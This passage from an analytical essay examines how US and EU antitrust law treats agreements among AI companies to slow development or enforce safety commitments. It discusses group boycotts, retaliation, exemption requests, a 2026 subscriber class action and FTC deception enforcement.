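A better defence might be that the engineers restricted price competition in the hope of safer designs, whereas an agreement to run a particular test before each release requires the precaution itself. Competitors often write product standards together, and courts generally judge those under the rule of reason. A promise to hold back all new capabilities for six months looks much less like a product standard.

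### Punishing alone

A firm that decides on its own to match a defector faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has agreed with nobody. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer announce in advance when it would refuse to sell to a dealer, and then refuse. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its requirements if a rival is careless is an announcement of this kind. Rivals may also copy each other, because the Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors does not by itself suggest an agreement.

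A firm acting alone can usually start a price war legally. A rival that sues over low prices has to prove that they were below cost and that the firm was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. A price war that ends with the old high prices restored, as the shipping conferences' wars often did, comes closest to meeting that test. But the conferences' members set their low prices together, and American courts treat agreed prices as price-fixing whether they are high or low.

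A firm can also get into legal trouble by stating its conditions publicly. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, described on a call with stock analysts the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. Although the rival didn't accept, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, treated the statement as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006.

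Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same has a similar form, but it asks for outside verification and its purpose is not to raise prices. There is no public sign that the FTC regards the offer as an invitation to collude. Still, a cautious lawyer would prefer a company to say what it will do without saying what it wants in return.

### Agreeing to retaliate

Suppose several AI companies agree on a limit and promise that if one exceeds it, the rest will race again. Racing again would restore competition, so the legal problem is the limit that the promise protects.

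Felstead thinks the antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Public pressure that leaves each company to decide for itself whether to pause raises little concern. A formal agreement to pause may be illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and order pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

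He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as duties to notify other members and consequences for defection, help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed. Economists advise members to settle in advance what counts as a breach and what the penalty is, but a lawyer might advise them not to put either in writing.

The law also weakens the payments and deposits that theorists suggest as punishments, because these need a binding contract and courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates the Sherman Act. A defector could try to recover its deposit by arguing that the whole agreement was illegal.

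A firm facing punishment also has a stronger threat if the members fear that prosecutors would see their safety agreement as a cartel. The Justice Department lets the first member that reports a criminal cartel escape prosecution, so the firm could threaten to report the others.

### Shutting a firm out

When competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, lawyers call it a group boycott. The Supreme Court considered one in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The guild's members designed dresses, which other manufacturers copied and sold more cheaply. Copying was legal because neither patents nor copyright protected the designs. The members agreed not to sell to any shop that also sold copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate, over half of them under threat of losing their supplies.

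The Fashion Originators' Guild of America sent shoppers into stores to look for copied dresses and ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those that broke its boycott by selling to blacklisted shops. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order to end these practices. It objected that the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own courts, and ruled that the boycott would be unlawful even if copying dresses were also illegal.

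A safety club with inspectors, a tribunal and fines would look much like the guild, and under the Court's last point, a target's own wrongdoing does not excuse the boycott. But the guild's members sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses at wholesale, so a boycotted shop lost access to most of them.

The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative warehouse. Any retailer could buy there at the same price, but members also received a share of the profits. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific, which sold both wholesale and retail, without giving it a hearing. Pacific said they were punishing it for competing as a wholesaler. The cooperative said Pacific had broken a rule by failing to report a change in its ownership.

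An appeals court had ruled the expulsion illegal per se because Pacific had no hearing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a buying group needs rules and has to be able to enforce them. An expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete. Otherwise, a court has to weigh the expulsion under the rule of reason.

By that standard, the American chemical association could probably have expelled a member that ignored Responsible Care, because the firm could still have made and sold chemicals. King and Lenox reported that antitrust law limited the association's penalties, but that probably doesn't fully explain why nobody was expelled. A group of AI companies could probably also stop sharing incident reports with a defector. If they persuaded every major supplier to deny it chips, a court would be much more likely to treat this like the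 guild's boycott.

Competition law is therefore strictest about the exclusions most likely to change a firm's conduct. Excluding a firm from something it can compete without is easier to defend, but less likely to change what the firm does.

If buyers insist on a seal of approval, withholding it can hurt a firm as much as withholding supplies. In the early 1980s, a maker of plastic conduit for electrical wiring sought approval in a fire-safety code that many American governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying immune from antitrust law, partly because the voters had a financial interest in the outcome. A safety club would be in a stronger legal position if firms did not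 vote on their competitors' certificates.

### Publishing what an evaluator finds

Each company can publish an evaluator's report on itself. A group can usually publish a true report about a member too, if it lets readers decide what to do. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued a professional body for calling an operation "experimental". The appeals court ruled for the academy because the academy had not stopped any member from performing the operation or punished those who did. If the group's members agreed to stop dealing with any firm that failed its evaluation, the report would become part of a boycott.

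Sending the findings to rivals can be riskier than publishing a verdict, depending on what the findings contain. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that the statement did not cover sharing information about output or strategic plans. The briefing says that sharing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation carries more legal risk.

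But rivals would need these facts to detect a breach of a pacing agreement, and competition authorities distrust exchanges of such information because they help cartels catch members who cheat. An evaluator who reported only whether a firm had kept its promise would reduce the legal risk and protect trade secrets.

### Asking the government to enforce

Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it ruled for railways that had campaigned for restrictions on truckers. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory waiting period. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress passed one, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

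Firms could not jointly withhold their products to pressure a government into passing a safety law. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better representation. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though its target was a government.

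Informal government approval does not protect an agreement either. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved of the scheme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that this gave them no immunity, since Congress had not authorized it. President Trump's support for the White House Accord would not protect a limit on AI development that its signatories agreed among themselves.

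### The European Union

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. *Antitrust At Scale* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that a senior European official stressed the ban on concerted practices in connection with pricing algorithms. The ban could also apply to AI companies that signalled to one another that they would slow down.

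The EU treaty lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited conduct. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the others. An agreement among AI companies to slow down a dangerous technology would also limit technical development, even though the carmakers were slowing down a safer one.

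European law also offers a defence that American law lacks in this form. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The EU's highest court has also accepted some professional rules that pursue a public interest, but in 2023 it said that firms cannot use this second defence when the object of their agreement is to restrict competition. European law is therefore unlikely to allow a bare promise to slow down, though a proportionate testing standard has a reasonable chance.

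Acting alone can be riskier for a dominant firm in Europe, because Article 102 prohibits it from abusing its position. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the European Commission has adopted comprehensive new guidance on how dominant firms can break the law by excluding rivals.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

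The complaint relies mainly on the public support that the heads of the other three AI companies gave Amodei's proposals on 12 September. It also cites the July statement that senior employees signed. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking for regulation either.

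The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day may have coordinated or acted independently. The July statement asked for government action, and competitors may make such requests together. A remark by OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, is better evidence. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on AI safety for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on speed, and he did not mention SpaceXAI.

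The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. A slowdown could hardly have affected anyone's subscription in six days, and afterwards Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google released four Gemini 4 models. The subscribers would have to prove that these products would have been better or arrived sooner without the alleged deal. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run would help them only if they could show it was part of an arrangement with the others.

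SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge has since refused to let it separate itself from the other three companies (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not establish that the four had an agreement.

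### Whether AI companies should get an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established firms from challengers, though The Indian Express noted that he was giving his personal opinion.

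Mondaq reports the other officials' views. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any AI company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption, because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, also considered existing laws sufficient.

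In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead makes the opposing case, that legal doubt prevents useful cooperation. He observes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly because they feared regulators. Even a company that expects to win has to consider years of litigation. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials decide, and the subscribers' lawsuit has since shown that the fear of litigation was reasonable.

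His evidence of actual deterrence is weak, though. Companies have other reasons not to show a competitor their unreleased models. Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI published its plan for agreed limits on AI more than two months after the lawsuit began.

Critics of an exemption suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal another attempt by incumbents to shape regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. But even if the companies want protection from lawsuits, they may be right that a real pacing agreement is legally dangerous.

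The two sides are often discussing different conduct. Officials who say the law already allows cooperation on safety usually mean information-sharing or joint testing, and the 2014 statement supports them. It doesn't help companies that want to agree on a speed limit, which face a real legal risk. Whether they should have an exemption depends on whether the public would be better off if they set the limit instead of Congress.

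As a middle course, Felstead suggests that Congress extend a federal law on joint research to cover limits tied to specific dangers, under a public process with time limits and reviews. The law already caps damages at the actual loss, which in the example would be $240 million instead of $720 million, and requires courts to apply the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

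Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026, and on 5 August it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

The agencies also have no general guidance in place on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew theirs in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July 2026 that they were working on a new version. Neither agency appears to have issued any guidance on AI safety since October. Most of the unnamed experts consulted for the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed an exemption, but many still wanted guidance. One warned that if agencies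 accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, other industries would offer excuses of their own.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The FTC can punish a defector without anyone else coordinating, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to mislead them.

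The FTC has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules. In 2012 it alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking them and misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's own code of conduct. Google paid $22.5 million.

The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order to stop, which may last 20 years, and imposes heavy fines only if the company breaks the order. It could fine Google because the company was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. Seven years is far too long in a technology race where a lead of a few months may matter.

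Ferguson said in August that the FTC's AI cases focused on companies whose products fall short of their marketing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The FTC has since begun investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the agency to compel executives to testify.

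The FTC might also act against a signatory of the White House Accord that told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had. The agency would have to show that the false statement mattered to customers. Amodei's claim that customers reward safe practices would help the FTC show this, including in a case against Anthropic.

A competitor can bring a similar case itself. American law lets a firm sue over false advertising that has cost it business, so a company that kept its promise could sue a defector that still advertised precautions it had dropped. It could do so without the other members' help, and a suit over a false advertisement raises none of the problems of a boycott.

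This kind of enforcement works best against specific claims about what a company is doing now. Many AI safety frameworks are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A company can also usually abandon a promise openly, as Anthropic did when it replaced its commitment to pause, because customers who know about the change are not deceived. The rule doesn't cover outsiders that promised nothing unless they make false claims about their safety. If the FTC pursued broken promises aggressively, companies might make fewer promises or hedge them more.
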